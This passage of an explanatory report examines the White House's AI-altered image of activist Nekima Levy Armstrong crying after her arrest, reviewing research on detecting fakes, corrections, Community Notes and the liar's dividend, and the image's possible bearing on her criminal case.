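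A second aim was to overwhelm critics. Steve Bannon, who advised Trump in his first term, called the method "all offense, all the time". In January 2025 the singer Selena Gomez posted a video of herself crying about deportations. The digital team responded with interviews of mothers whose children had been killed by undocumented immigrants, and with a video of handcuff chains rattling on a deportation flight. The flight video imitated ASMR, a genre of soothing sounds, and drew more than 100 million views. Dorr told Harwell and Ellison that the team had wanted to push back "in the harshest, most forceful way possible". Gomez deleted her video without giving a reason.

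The swaggering style of these posts has a reasonable argument behind it. Elected governments are entitled to explain their policies, many people no longer read newspapers, and a dull press release about deportations would reach almost nobody. Dorr reported that half of the White House's Instagram views came from people who didn't follow the account. The Biden White House and campaign had used memes too, embracing "Dark Brandon", which recast the president as a menacing superhero.

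Views are weak evidence of persuasion because a view from a disgusted opponent counts the same as one from someone the video persuaded. The White House's post of the Ghibli-style drawing had 133,000 likes after a day, while one user who quoted it to attack Trump got more than 225,000. Much of the post's audience may have disapproved of it.

The altered image also did worse than the cartoon at getting attention, which was the strategy's aim. The cartoon had more than 51 million views in a day, while the altered photograph had about six million after two weeks. The cartoon benefited from a craze, so the comparison isn't exact, but the White House clearly didn't need a believable fake to get attention. It could have posted an obvious caricature of Levy Armstrong instead. People would still have called that cruel, but fact-checkers wouldn't have had to establish whether she cried.

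### Its critics

Some critics objected to the tone. After the deportation-flight video, Democrats on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that finding entertainment in it was "truly vile". Axios' *Trump turns migrants into memes to promote deportation agenda* (2025) contrasted the humour with warnings about inhumane conditions for detainees, and portrayed the administration as enjoying the outrage.

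Index on Censorship (2025), a free-expression organisation, argued that the government was using viral trends to distract from unlawful acts. It discussed a Ghibli-style picture of Trump and Vance as strongmen that the White House posted in April 2025, while the administration was sending people to El Salvador without due process. The distraction argument is plausible but hard to prove, since the memes were about deportations and drew attention to them. The Ghibli craze may have brought some people to an immigration story they would otherwise have missed. The organisation also compared an AI image posted by the Labor Department in August 2025 to Soviet and Nazi propaganda art.

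Academics who study propaganda raised a more basic concern with Harwell and Ellison in March 2025, before most of the cases in the table. Anya Schiffrin of Columbia University thought a steady supply of viral state media would help this and later administrations stifle dissent. Renee Hobbs of the University of Rhode Island saw an attempt to replace the mainstream press with partisan outlets that would act as "purveyors of reality". Hobbs's phrase fits the altered image of Armstrong better than the posts it originally described, since a picture of Trump in a crown doesn't compete with any news photograph.

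Katherine Ognyanova, who teaches communication at Rutgers University, told Tuquero that earlier presidents had also distorted reality, but that there was "no precedent for this regular dissemination of deepfakes from the Oval Office". She said the format was also convenient because the videos "make a splash" and Trump can call them jokes if asked about them.

### AI images from opponents and from Minneapolis

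Trump's opponents have adopted some of the same methods, as AFP noted in Khaleej Times the day after the arrest. The best-known example is the press office of Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, which began imitating Trump's posts in August 2025 with capital letters, boasts and AI pictures such as one of Newsom on Mount Rushmore. The press office's account is also an official government account, so anyone who thinks governments shouldn't publish AI memes at all has to object to its posts as well as the White House's. However, the Mount Rushmore picture is more like the one of Trump as pope than the altered arrest photo, because it parodied a powerful man's vanity and didn't mislead anyone about what had happened to a private citizen.

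The fakes that circulated after the shootings in Minneapolis were harder to recognise. Huamani describes a "deluge" of AI-edited imagery from across the political spectrum after federal agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Good had been in her car, and several AI videos soon showed women driving away from officers who had told them to stop. Others showed invented raids, or people shouting at officers and throwing food in their faces.

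Jeremy Carrasco, the AI debunker, thought most of these videos came from accounts using popular search terms such as "ICE" to earn money from clicks. He said many viewers opposed the agency, and some might be watching the confrontations as "fan fiction", hoping to see people fight back. The makers may not have cared about the politics, but their videos could still give supporters of the protests false beliefs about what was happening in the city.

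The altered image appeared among these fakes for people following events in Minnesota that month, but it came from an account with a government verification tick. Carrasco doubted that most viewers could tell what was fake. He thought they would notice a street sign covered in gibberish in a video only in the "best-case scenario". The image of Levy Armstrong contained no garbled text, and its caption spelled her name correctly.

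## Why experts were alarmed, and what experiments show

On 27 January, five days after the arrest, the Associated Press published the reactions of several people who study or debunk misinformation. Jeremy Carrasco thought that most viewers can't tell AI fakes from real footage. Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, said that an altered picture from a credible source "crystallizes an idea of what's happening", which suggests that a later correction might not undo its influence. Spikes and Hany Farid both worried that such posts were eroding trust in the federal government's information. Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at UCLA, feared that AI would leave people with no common understanding of what counts as truth or evidence. He added that officials who post AI content give other powerful people permission to post unlabelled fakes.

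These are claims about how people behave, and experimenters have tested most of them, though with other pictures and other sources.

### Can viewers tell?

Carrasco was speaking about AI videos in general, but there is also plenty of evidence on still pictures. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed an online Microsoft game in which each player judged 15 pictures as real or AI-made. About 12,500 people finished the game in the first eight days of August 2024. They made roughly 287,000 judgements, of which 62 per cent were right.

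That result is worse than it looks, because about two thirds of the pictures were AI-made and a player who called everything fake would have scored about 68 per cent. The published totals also imply that players mistook around four in ten of the genuine photographs for fakes. Players did worst on a real photograph of American troops in Afghanistan, which only 12.6 per cent judged correctly.

Players did best with pictures of people, which Roca and colleagues suggest is because humans are so good at faces that they notice when one is wrong. But players spotted fewer than half of the fake faces from an older type of generator, whose output looks like amateur snapshots. They also spotted fewer than half of the "inpaintings", real photographs in which software had replaced one element. The altered image has something in common with both, since it looks like an ordinary still from a video and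 has one false face in a real scene. The comparison is approximate, because the game's inpaintings replaced randomly chosen objects and did not change anyone's expression.

Other tests give very different scores. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used deliberately difficult pictures, and its 165 participants got 54 per cent right, barely better than guessing. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76 per cent of the AI images and 74 per cent of the photographs. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025), on research led by Matthew Groh of Northwestern, reports a score of about five in six and says people did better the longer they looked.

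Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of pictures. Some AI images in *Characterizing Photorealism* fooled 1 per cent of participants, and others fooled 68 per cent. An average across them is a poor guide to any particular fake, and nobody has published figures on how often the altered image fools people.

All these experiments asked people to look for fakes. Someone scrolling past an arrest picture on an official account hasn't been asked to, and may spend less time on it than the seven seconds or so that Pavão's participants spent on each picture. But the experiments also removed context that helps people in real life, such as the many replies on X that called the White House's picture manipulated. The generators in Microsoft's game are now out of date, and Roca and colleagues expected their results to overestimate how well people do now.

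Carrasco's claim is reasonably well supported for a picture like this one, which had no visible defects and showed something that often happens at arrests. The experiments don't establish that most viewers believed the picture was real.

### What survives a correction

Psychologists were studying doctored news photographs long before AI could make them. Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007), in *Changing History*, added crowds to a picture of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest in Beijing, and menacing protesters and riot police to a picture of a 2003 anti-war protest in Rome. The study had 299 participants, according to UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007). People who saw the altered Rome picture remembered a more violent event and were less inclined to join future protests. They were also four times as likely as people who saw the genuine picture to say that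 someone had died, Slate reported.

Slate then tried the technique on its own readers in 2010, using five false scenes involving American politicians. Half of the participants remembered the false scenes as true. When Slate told them that one of the four incidents they had seen was fake, 37 per cent picked the wrong one. The participants were Slate readers who volunteered, so the percentages may not apply to other people.

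Sacchi and colleagues thought that doctored photographs worked because they looked authentic. Robert Nash, a psychologist at Aston University, tested that explanation in *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*. His experiment used an alteration unusually similar to the White House's. He started with a real picture of a runner carrying the Olympic torch past cheering crowds in 2012. A graphic artist added protesters and riot police and changed the runner's face from jubilant to worried. Of 203 British adults, some saw the genuine picture, some the doctored one, and some the doctored one with a prominent note that it had been "Photoshopped".

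Nash then asked how many of every thousand spectators had come to protest. The median answer was 5 among people who saw the genuine picture, 35 among those who saw the unlabelled fake and 10 among those who saw the labelled fake. Two more experiments used a picture of the 2011 royal wedding. Instead of labelling a fake, Nash made one deliberately bad, with details such as a police motorcycle missing its front wheel.

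Psychologists usually report such differences as an effect size, d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The answers Nash collected were too lopsided for the plain formula, so the published figures come from an equivalent measure. Over the three experiments, with 589 people in the analysis, believable fakes raised estimates of the number of protesters by the equivalent of 0.70 standard deviations, and obvious fakes raised them by 0.50. The difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance.

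Most other beliefs hardly changed. The fakes didn't affect how people felt about the wedding or whether they would join a protest themselves, so Nash did not reproduce the earlier finding about future protests. The fakes most strongly affected beliefs about what the pictures literally showed. By analogy, somebody who knows that the altered image is false might still come away with a vague impression that Levy Armstrong was distressed. The tears would be much less likely to change that person's opinion of the church protest. Even the inference about her distress is an extrapolation, because Nash changed the runner's face together with the crowd and did not ask how the runner had felt.

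In more recent experiments, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake video of an invented person confessing to something. In two experiments a local official admitted to taking a bribe, and in a third a vegan influencer admitted to eating meat. Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and others got no warning. A control group in the bribery experiments watched a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the confession.

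The table gives the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Experiment and video | No warning | General reminder | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people), deepfake | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% |
| 2 (275 people), deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| 2, genuine video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| 3 (223 people), deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
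| 3, genuine video | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The figure was 10 to 12 per cent in the control groups. The specific warning in the second experiment therefore removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. Some participants may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at people who said they knew the video was fake. Between 45 and 54 per cent of them still relied on the video to conclude that the person was guilty.

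The participants had more reason to be influenced by the video than real viewers would, because the official and the influencer were fictional and the video was almost the only information anyone had about them. Someone asked to judge a character in a story might reasonably treat a confession as part of the plot, even after a warning. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, and it could explain much of the effect. People who saw both pictures of Levy Armstrong had an advantage over the participants, because they could replace the false version with a true one.

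In another respect, the experiments made warnings look too effective. Participants read them before the video, whereas most people who saw a correction of the altered image had probably seen the picture first. A stronger warning may not help much either, judging by *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which used a deepfake of a witness accusing somebody of a crime.

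PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which fact-checks made people less likely to think that a video was real but did not repair the politician's reputation. Levy Armstrong complained mainly of humiliation, so the finding about reputation is probably the more relevant one for her. Participants' ill feeling toward the politician had largely faded within a week, however. They saw the videos in an isolated experiment, while the picture of Levy Armstrong stayed on the White House's account and kept reappearing in the news.

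### Do Community Notes arrive in time?

People who saw the post on X were most likely to see it corrected by the Community Note beneath it. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates the effect of such notes by comparing each post that received one with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of similar posts that didn't. After a note appeared, further reposts were 55 per cent lower than expected for right-leaning posts and 42 per cent lower for left-leaning ones. Notes were associated with larger reductions on posts with pictures or video than on text alone, which is encouraging here because the White House posted a picture. But timing mattered, and a late note may even draw attention to a post that was no longer spreading.

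Other researchers are less sure. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one study in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61 per cent and another, by the same team, that found no effect on engagement. Researchers agree more that notes help the people who read them. Participants who saw a note were better at identifying misleading posts, whatever their politics, and trusted the note more than a bare label such as "Checked by fact-checkers".

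The delay is a bigger problem than the wording. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, concludes that slow notes limit its overall effect. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which sampled about 30,000 notes on health posts, reports a median of 10.4 hours between a post and its first note, and another 7.2 hours before the note got a verdict. Almost 88 per cent of the notes never got enough ratings to appear.

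At that pace, a note would have appeared on the White House's post at about half past four the next morning, after the post had drawn millions of views. The actual note may well have come faster than the health notes did, since the picture was famous and the evidence was one click away on Noem's account. But a note can only reach people who see the post after the note is added, or who come back to it.

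### Trust in what the government publishes

Spikes told the Associated Press that the government should be "a place where you can trust the information". No published study appears to have measured how the altered image affected that trust, or how many people it convinced that Levy Armstrong had cried.

The nearest measure is YouGov's *Acceptability of Presidential Actions poll results* (2026), from a poll taken from 2 to 5 February, less than two weeks after the arrest. In it, 74 per cent of adult citizens thought it unacceptable for a president to post AI-altered content about real events, 10 per cent thought it acceptable, and the rest weren't sure. The figures for banning library books on topics the president opposes were identical. Americans therefore broadly share the experts' disapproval, but these figures don't measure whether they trust official information less as a result.

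Trust in government information was already low two months before the arrest. Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* reports that in November 2025 only 31 per cent of 1,501 American adults said they trusted information from the US government, while 37 per cent trusted AI searches. Pew Research Center's *Trump Loses Ground on Several Personal Traits as Approval Rating Slips* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a majority of respondents said ethics and honesty in government had declined during Trump's term. This is consistent with what Spikes and Farid feared, but it could have many other causes. Federal agents killed two people in Minneapolis in the same month as the arrest, and no national survey could separate the effect of one picture from the effect of those killings.

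In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image, and with or without a credit or label. Interest in the outlet's newsletter hardly differed between the groups. Participants were also poor at remembering where the picture had come from, so many were unlikely to have held it against the outlet. This suggests that one AI image does little harm to a publisher's standing. But the AI image was chosen to match the photograph, and the experiment did not test what happens when a publisher is caught faking a picture of an arrest.

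The same design would work for the altered image. One group would see the original photograph, another the altered image, and a third the altered image with its Community Note, all under the White House's name. The researchers would then ask whether Levy Armstrong had cried and whether participants trusted other official information, such as a storm warning. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group for a good chance (80 per cent) of detecting an effect of size d:

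n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

For a small effect of 0.2, that comes to 400 people per group, or 1,200 altogether, which is an ordinary online survey.

Such an experiment would probably find that deception and distrust affect different people, because viewers have no new reason to doubt the White House unless they learn that the tears were fake. Fact-checkers therefore reduce deception but unavoidably increase distrust.

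Losing trust may not always be bad, either. If an account posts fake arrest pictures, its readers are right to trust it less. Spikes seemed to see this difficulty and described himself as "always kind of skeptical of the term trust". The damage comes when an unrelated picture makes people stop believing true and useful official information. The storm-warning question would test whether distrust spreads like that.

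### Denying true evidence

Srinivasan's fear about truth and evidence is close to what law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake when people know that fakes are common. On this view, the altered image could do harm even if it fooled nobody, by reminding people how easy it is to fake a picture.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians no longer in office, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true these days,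 and in another, the politician blamed opponents.

When people read about the scandal as text, both replies raised support for the politician, the appeal to uncertainty by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of people would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 per cent when the politician called the story fake. Support rose even among supporters of the other party.

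Calling a genuine video a deepfake did not raise support for the politician in three of four comparisons. The exception was the reply attacking opponents, which raised support by 0.14 in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. Trust in the media was no lower after a false claim of fakery than when the politician stayed silent, although Schiff and colleagues had expected it to fall. They suggest that trust may already have been too low for one more claim to matter. Trust was 0.12 lower after a false claim than after an apology, perhaps because a politician who apologises confirms that the reporters were right.

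Another result doesn't fit the theory well. In the third experiment, claiming fakery raised support by 0.10 more than an apology did, but by only 0.06 more than a plain denial did, and the second difference could easily be due to chance. If a plain denial works nearly as well, the dividend may come from lying in general, and the spread of deepfakes may have added little to it.

Clark and Lewandowsky also put warnings on genuine videos. In the bribery experiment, falsely labelling the real confession a deepfake cut the share of people who relied on it from about 90 to 66 per cent. The general reminder that deepfakes exist also lowered the average guilt rating for the real video (d = 0.60), although it did not clearly make people more likely to call the video fake. That is the best experimental sign that knowing deepfakes exist can make people give less weight to real evidence. However, each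 group had only about 39 people, and the false label had no clear effect in the influencer experiment.

None of these researchers tested photographs, which may be easier to deny than video and harder to deny than text. Their data also come from 2021 to 2024, before convincing AI video was routine in the news, so people may now be more willing to believe that a real recording is fake. In a further experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checks can eliminate the liar's dividend.

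By posting the altered image, the White House may have weakened its own authentic evidence, such as the pictures of ICE detainees that a spokesperson had to vouch for that same week. Nobody in the government claimed a liar's dividend over Levy Armstrong's arrest, since the White House did not dispute that the tears were fake.

### Permission for other politicians

Nobody appears to have directly tested Srinivasan's claim about permission, which concerns what politicians do. The best evidence is a handful of examples, including the parodies of Trump from Gavin Newsom's press office and federal agencies' copying of the White House's style. In the 2025 race for mayor of New York, Andrew Cuomo's campaign was widely criticized for running an AI-generated advertisement featuring his opponent, Zohran Mamdani. More than half of campaign consultants now use AI regularly, according to FiftyPlusOne's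 *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026).

Newsom's parodies were mostly too obvious to fool anyone, and the other examples are hard to attribute to the White House's influence, because AI tools became cheap and good for everyone at the same time. Cuomo's advertisement came out before the altered image, so the image can't have inspired it. To show that official posts make others more willing to publish altered images, a researcher would need something like a survey experiment on political staff, in which half read about the White House's picture before deciding whether to publish a similar one.

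Public opinion ought to discourage imitators, at least when the fake is obvious. YouGov's *Most Americans react negatively when shown three AI-generated videos* found that 70 per cent of respondents disapproved of the video of Trump's jet dumping excrement on protesters. In Axios' *Poll* (2026), 87 per cent of Americans reacted negatively to an image of Trump as Jesus, as did 80 per cent of his 2024 voters. FiftyPlusOne argues that AI advertisements may backfire on the candidates who use them. But the video and the image were open fantasies, and a politician might hope that a believable fake would escape the backlash because people wouldn't notice it.

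### The case against alarm

*Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review of the published experiments, concludes that "speculation and scare mongering" about deepfakes have far outpaced research into their actual harms. Many of the experiments had poor methods. They often didn't compare a deepfake with the same lie told in plain text, so they couldn't show whether the technology had any additional effect.

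One experiment that did include text gives the sceptics partial support. In PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, 6 per cent of participants falsely remembered an invented event after reading about it, compared with 14 per cent after seeing an amateur deepfake and 25 per cent after seeing a better one from a paid service. But the deepfakes had only a modest effect on political attitudes, and no effect for one of the two stories. Nash similarly found a clear effect, but it was almost entirely limited to what the picture showed.

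Schiff and colleagues also summarise a broader argument that misinformation persuades few people. Most people see little of it, and those who see a lot tend to be strong partisans already. Readers allow for the bias of a source they know, and a single false message competes with everything else a person hears about the subject.

This argument is fairly strong when applied to the altered image. Many of the White House account's followers probably disliked Levy Armstrong's politics already, so a picture of her sobbing would have done little to change their minds. Critics also exposed the fake within hours.

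### When the source is a government

The argument that people see little misinformation is weakest in this case, because it is about fringe websites and anonymous accounts. The White House's post drew millions of views, and official accounts reach people who don't follow them. Only one in ten Americans say they follow Homeland Security on social media, but 35 per cent say they often or sometimes see its posts, according to YouGov's *How Americans feel about Department of Homeland Security social media posts*.

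A fake posted by the government is also less likely to be exposed quickly. Reporters who doubt an anonymous picture of an arrest can ask the government whether it is real, but that check is worth little when the government is the source. This fake was exposed quickly largely because Noem's account had posted the original.

The point about biased sources is harder to judge. Nash reviews evidence that false suggestions usually need a credible source to work, and a government seems more credible than a stranger online. But only 31 per cent of Americans trust the government's information, so many viewers would have been suspicious from the start. The effect may therefore have been strongest among the president's supporters. This is consistent with earlier work that Nash describes, in which people were more likely to "remember" invented political events that suited their own side.

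None of the experiments described here tested whether the same fake has a different effect when it comes from a government rather than an unknown account. Clark and Lewandowsky propose testing whether people trust a warning more from the police, a platform or a fact-checker, but that would vary only the source of the correction. Until somebody varies the source of the fake, the sceptics' results are a reasonable guide to how little one picture changes political opinions, but a poor guide to how many people a government can reach with a false one.

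### How well each claim holds up

The evidence is best for narrow claims about what an individual viewer believes after seeing a picture, and thinnest for claims about institutions.

| Claim | State of the evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers mistake such pictures for real ones | Well supported for realistic edits, though scores vary widely | No test of the altered image or of changed expressions |
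| A false picture keeps some influence after a warning or correction | Well supported in the short term | Whether it lasts for real people when the true picture is available |
| Community Notes reduce the spread | Partly supported, with conflicting estimates | Notes often come too late |
| Trust in government information falls | Untested for official fakes | No experiment has used a government as the source |
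| True evidence becomes easier to deny | Partly supported, clearly for text and mostly not for video | Photographs, and whether deepfakes add to the effect of a plain denial |
| Official fakes license other politicians | Untested, with a few suggestive examples | No way yet to separate imitation from cheaper tools |

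## The altered image in the criminal case

The altered image could affect the criminal case, although it has no bearing on whether Levy Armstrong committed the crimes charged in the indictment of 29 January. It might have prejudiced future jurors, it might help prove that the government charged her out of spite, and a judge might consider it misconduct serious enough to stop the prosecution. Her lawyers could also use it to attack the government's credibility when prosecutors present photographs and video.

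Lawyers began weighing these possibilities soon after the tears were exposed as fake. The lawyers included former federal prosecutors Barbara McQuade, Samuel Buell and Ken White, and defence lawyers Jeffrey Lichtman and Ron Kuby. Most expected the defence to raise the image but did not expect it to end the case. The legal tests support that view.

### Prejudice to the jury

The Sixth Amendment guarantees an impartial jury. An extrajudicial statement is a public statement about a pending case, made outside court, that could prejudice the jury. The White House's post fits that description well. Someone who believed it would have come to jury selection thinking that Levy Armstrong had organised riots and had broken down in tears when agents arrested her.

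Courts usually deal with pretrial publicity by questioning prospective jurors. People who have heard about a case can still serve if they can put it aside and decide on the evidence. A judge can also postpone the trial or move it to another district. Courts presume that publicity has spoiled a whole jury pool only in extreme cases, such as *Rideau v. Louisiana* (1963), in which a local television station had repeatedly broadcast the defendant's filmed confession. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to presume that publicity had prejudiced the jury against an executive of the energy company Enron. It considered the size of the community, whether the coverage included anything as damaging as a confession, and how long before the trial the coverage appeared.

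The altered image does poorly on all three. Minnesota has millions of people, the image showed Levy Armstrong crying rather than confessing, and no jury had been seated ten months after the post. Much of the coverage told people that the picture was fake, so a juror who remembered it might be angrier with the White House than with her. Prosecutors would therefore also have reason to ask prospective jurors about it.

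In June, a judge in the same district took official posts more seriously in the case of Nasra Ahmed, another of Jordan Kushner's clients. Prosecutors had accused Ahmed of resisting immigration officers and spitting in one's face. The complaint was under seal on 28 January when Attorney General Pam Bondi announced on X that agents had arrested 16 "Minnesota rioters". Bondi named them, including Ahmed, and added booking photographs. The first post drew more than 3.3 million views. Homeland Security then posted Ahmed's photograph with the caption "ARRESTED: ASSAULT, SPITTING ON OFFICER". The White House had put similar wording on Levy Armstrong's picture six days earlier.

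In May the government asked to drop Ahmed's case while keeping the right to charge her again, but Judge John Tunheim dismissed it permanently. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Dismissing Case With Prejudice* (2026), he found that Bondi's posts had violated the sealing order, that the government had probably violated several Justice Department policies on publicity, and that its actions "undermined the presumption of innocence".

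Levy Armstrong's lawyers can quote that language, but the ruling gives them only limited help. The posts were one of three grounds, along with Tunheim's objections that the government had given no real reason for dropping the case and appeared to be evading an order about evidence it owed the defence. Most importantly, the prosecutors in that case wanted to drop it, so Tunheim only had to decide whether they could bring it again. Levy Armstrong wants a judge to end a prosecution that the government is still pursuing. Her complaint is more serious in one respect, because her image was altered and Ahmed's photograph was real.

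### Vindictive prosecution

A vindictive prosecution is one brought to punish someone for using a legal right, which violates due process. A defendant can prove it with objective evidence that the prosecutor meant to punish them for using that right. They can also show circumstances that make vindictiveness reasonably likely, in which case the court presumes it and the government must give a legitimate explanation. A defendant who can't do either may still persuade the judge to order the government to hand over documents and to schedule a hearing on its motives.

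Courts assume that prosecutors act properly, and they are especially reluctant to presume vindictiveness before trial. In *United States v. Goodwin* (1982), prosecutors obtained a felony indictment after a man facing minor charges asked for a jury trial. The Supreme Court declined to presume that they were punishing him for the request.

The altered image is hard to use as evidence of motive because the White House posted it, while the Justice Department brought the charges. Prosecutors also asked for a warrant two days before the post, so the image can only be evidence of an attitude that the administration may already have had. It is also hard to present the FACE Act charge as retaliation for Levy Armstrong's video. Micko had refused that charge, and the January indictment added it after Levy Armstrong had publicly contradicted the White House, but prosecutors had wanted it since 20 January.

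Her lawyers also have to separate the protest from the alleged crime. She had a right to denounce ICE and the ICE official who serves as a pastor at the church. Prosecutors can reply that they charged her for planning to disrupt a service. They have recordings of her explaining the plan, and the mocking image posted afterwards doesn't change what she said.

Kilmar Abrego Garcia's successful motion to dismiss his case shows how much more a defendant may need. The government wrongly deported him to El Salvador in March 2025, and he sued. It brought him back that June to face charges of smuggling migrants, based on a 2022 traffic stop in Tennessee. In its first ruling on his claim, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee held that the motion was not ready for decision. The court held an evidentiary hearing in February 2026, where the witnesses included Robert McGuire, a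 senior federal prosecutor. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* draws on that hearing and three earlier ones, and notes that the judge considered the witnesses' testimony only "to the extent that it is credible". The court dismissed the case as vindictive on 22 May.

Abrego Garcia could point to suspicious timing, because the government brought no charges over the traffic stop for more than two years, then prosecuted him after he embarrassed it in court. Levy Armstrong's case has no such delay. Prosecutors sought charges against her within two days of the protest, which is both the speech she says they are punishing and the conduct they call a crime.

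The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation that tracks extremist groups, has made a similar claim in a federal court in Alabama, arguing that it has proof of actual vindictiveness and asking the court to dismiss its indictment. Prosecutors charged it with fraud, false statements to a bank and conspiracy to launder money, alleging that it raised money to fight groups such as the Ku Klux Klan while secretly paying some of their leaders. In *United States of America v. LaMonica McIver*, a New Jersey congresswoman's claims of vindictive and selective prosecution failed. The Minnesota court does not have to follow either that decision or the one in Abrego Garcia's favour.

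### Outrageous government misconduct

A court can also dismiss a case if the government behaved so badly that a prosecution would violate due process. The Eighth Circuit asks whether the conduct "shocks the conscience of the court". The Supreme Court raised the possibility of such a defence in *United States v. Russell* (1973), in which an undercover agent had supplied an ingredient to people making methamphetamine, but found that the agent's conduct was not bad enough. These claims rarely succeed, and most concern how agents investigated a crime or encouraged someone to commit it.

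The image doesn't fit that pattern. The White House made it after the protest, and the image produced no confession or other evidence against Levy Armstrong. A judge could find it disgraceful and still conclude that it had not made her trial unfair.

The altered image would be more persuasive as part of a complaint about the whole arrest, alongside the tackling of the wrong woman, the abandoned surrender plan and the agent's broken promise about Twitter. Together, these facts make a decent argument that officials treated the arrest as publicity, though a judge may not find that this shocks the conscience.

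Other Minnesota defendants have made similar arguments. Valentine's lawyers objected to Bondi calling her a rioter and posting a photograph of her in ankle shackles. The government later dropped that case, and after Valentine raised no objection, the court left the government free to charge her again. Ahmed had also filed a motion based on outrageous conduct, but Tunheim ruled under the rule on dropping charges, so he did not have to apply the harder test for outrageous conduct.

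### The motion that cited the image

Levy Armstrong's lawyers first used the image within days of the indictment, in a motion asking the court to lift restrictions on her release, according to Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake*. She needed permission to travel to other states or abroad and could not have a gun in her home. Her lawyers argued that the gun ban infringed her husband's Second Amendment rights. The co-defendants released on 30 January did not face the same conditions.

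The motion described Noem's photograph and the White House's version, and accused the White House of adding tears to Levy Armstrong's image and "making her face darker". It suggested that the week's events had alerted the court to the government's bad faith, which might explain why the court had been easier on the others. It also accused the Justice Department of using Levy Armstrong's mugshot as a "trophy", the word she had used to the agent filming her.

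This was a sensible use of the picture, because judges have wide discretion over release conditions and her lawyers did not have to meet any of the tests for dismissal. The comparison with her co-defendants was the better argument, though. Release conditions are supposed to ensure that a defendant comes back to court and doesn't endanger anyone, and her 23 years in Minnesota, her family and her two businesses are much more relevant to those questions than a fake picture is.

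The outcome of the request is unclear. NACDL's *United States v. Levy-Armstrong et al*, a selection of the main filings kept by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, contains no ruling on it. The selection does show that William Kelly won part of a similar motion on 23 March and that the court rejected the government's appeal on 6 April. The judges were therefore willing to relax conditions for at least one defendant, who had no doctored photograph to cite.

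### Thirty-nine defendants, then 38

On 26 February prosecutors obtained a superseding indictment, which replaced the earlier one and charged 39 people, including the original nine. One of the new defendants, Heather Lewis, maintained that she had never entered the church. She had been in a nearby supermarket car park collecting items from an auction, according to Particle's *Judge Dismisses With Prejudice Case of Mistaken Identity*. Her lawyer blamed investigators for matching phone location data and protest video to her driving licence.

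On 20 March, the government asked to drop the charges against Heather Danae Lewis. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Dismissing Indictment as to Defendant Heather Danae Lewis* (2026) granted the request three days later and barred prosecutors from charging her again. The mistake was unrelated to the altered image, but it gave the remaining defendants an example of the government misreading video.

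Georgia Fort, an independent journalist who filmed the protest, found another error. Timothy Gerber, the agent whose January affidavit set out the case for the first arrests, swore in at least 15 search warrant applications that video showed Fort "chanting with agitators". The footage did not show this, as prosecutors eventually conceded. Fort's lawyers, Leita Walker and four colleagues, describe the episode in *Georgia Ellyse Fort's Motion to Dismiss Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution* (2026). Gerber had also written that Fort used her camera "as the weapon" to frighten the congregation. These errors are a reason to be careful with Gerber's account of the protest where no recording supports it.

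The defendants wanted to know whether the grand jury had heard the same false claims. Grand jury proceedings are normally secret, and in June the court refused to disclose the transcripts. After the defendants appealed, it ordered the government in July to produce them for the judge to read privately. In August News From The States, a network of state news sites, citing The New York Times, reported that prosecutors had offered to let 29 defendants plead guilty to a single misdemeanour. Fort was not among them. All 38 defendants were still contesting the charges in November, so it seems nobody had taken the offer.

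### The White House's post about Don Lemon

Don Lemon's lawyers have based a claim of vindictive prosecution on a different White House post. Agents arrested Lemon, a journalist, at a Los Angeles hotel at about midnight, although his lawyers had tried to arrange a surrender. The agents held him until 2 p.m. before his first court appearance. At 9:50 that morning, 30 January, the White House account posted a picture of him with the words "When life gives you lemons...". *Don Lemon's Motion to Dismiss the Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution*, filed in August, calls this a "humiliation ritual".

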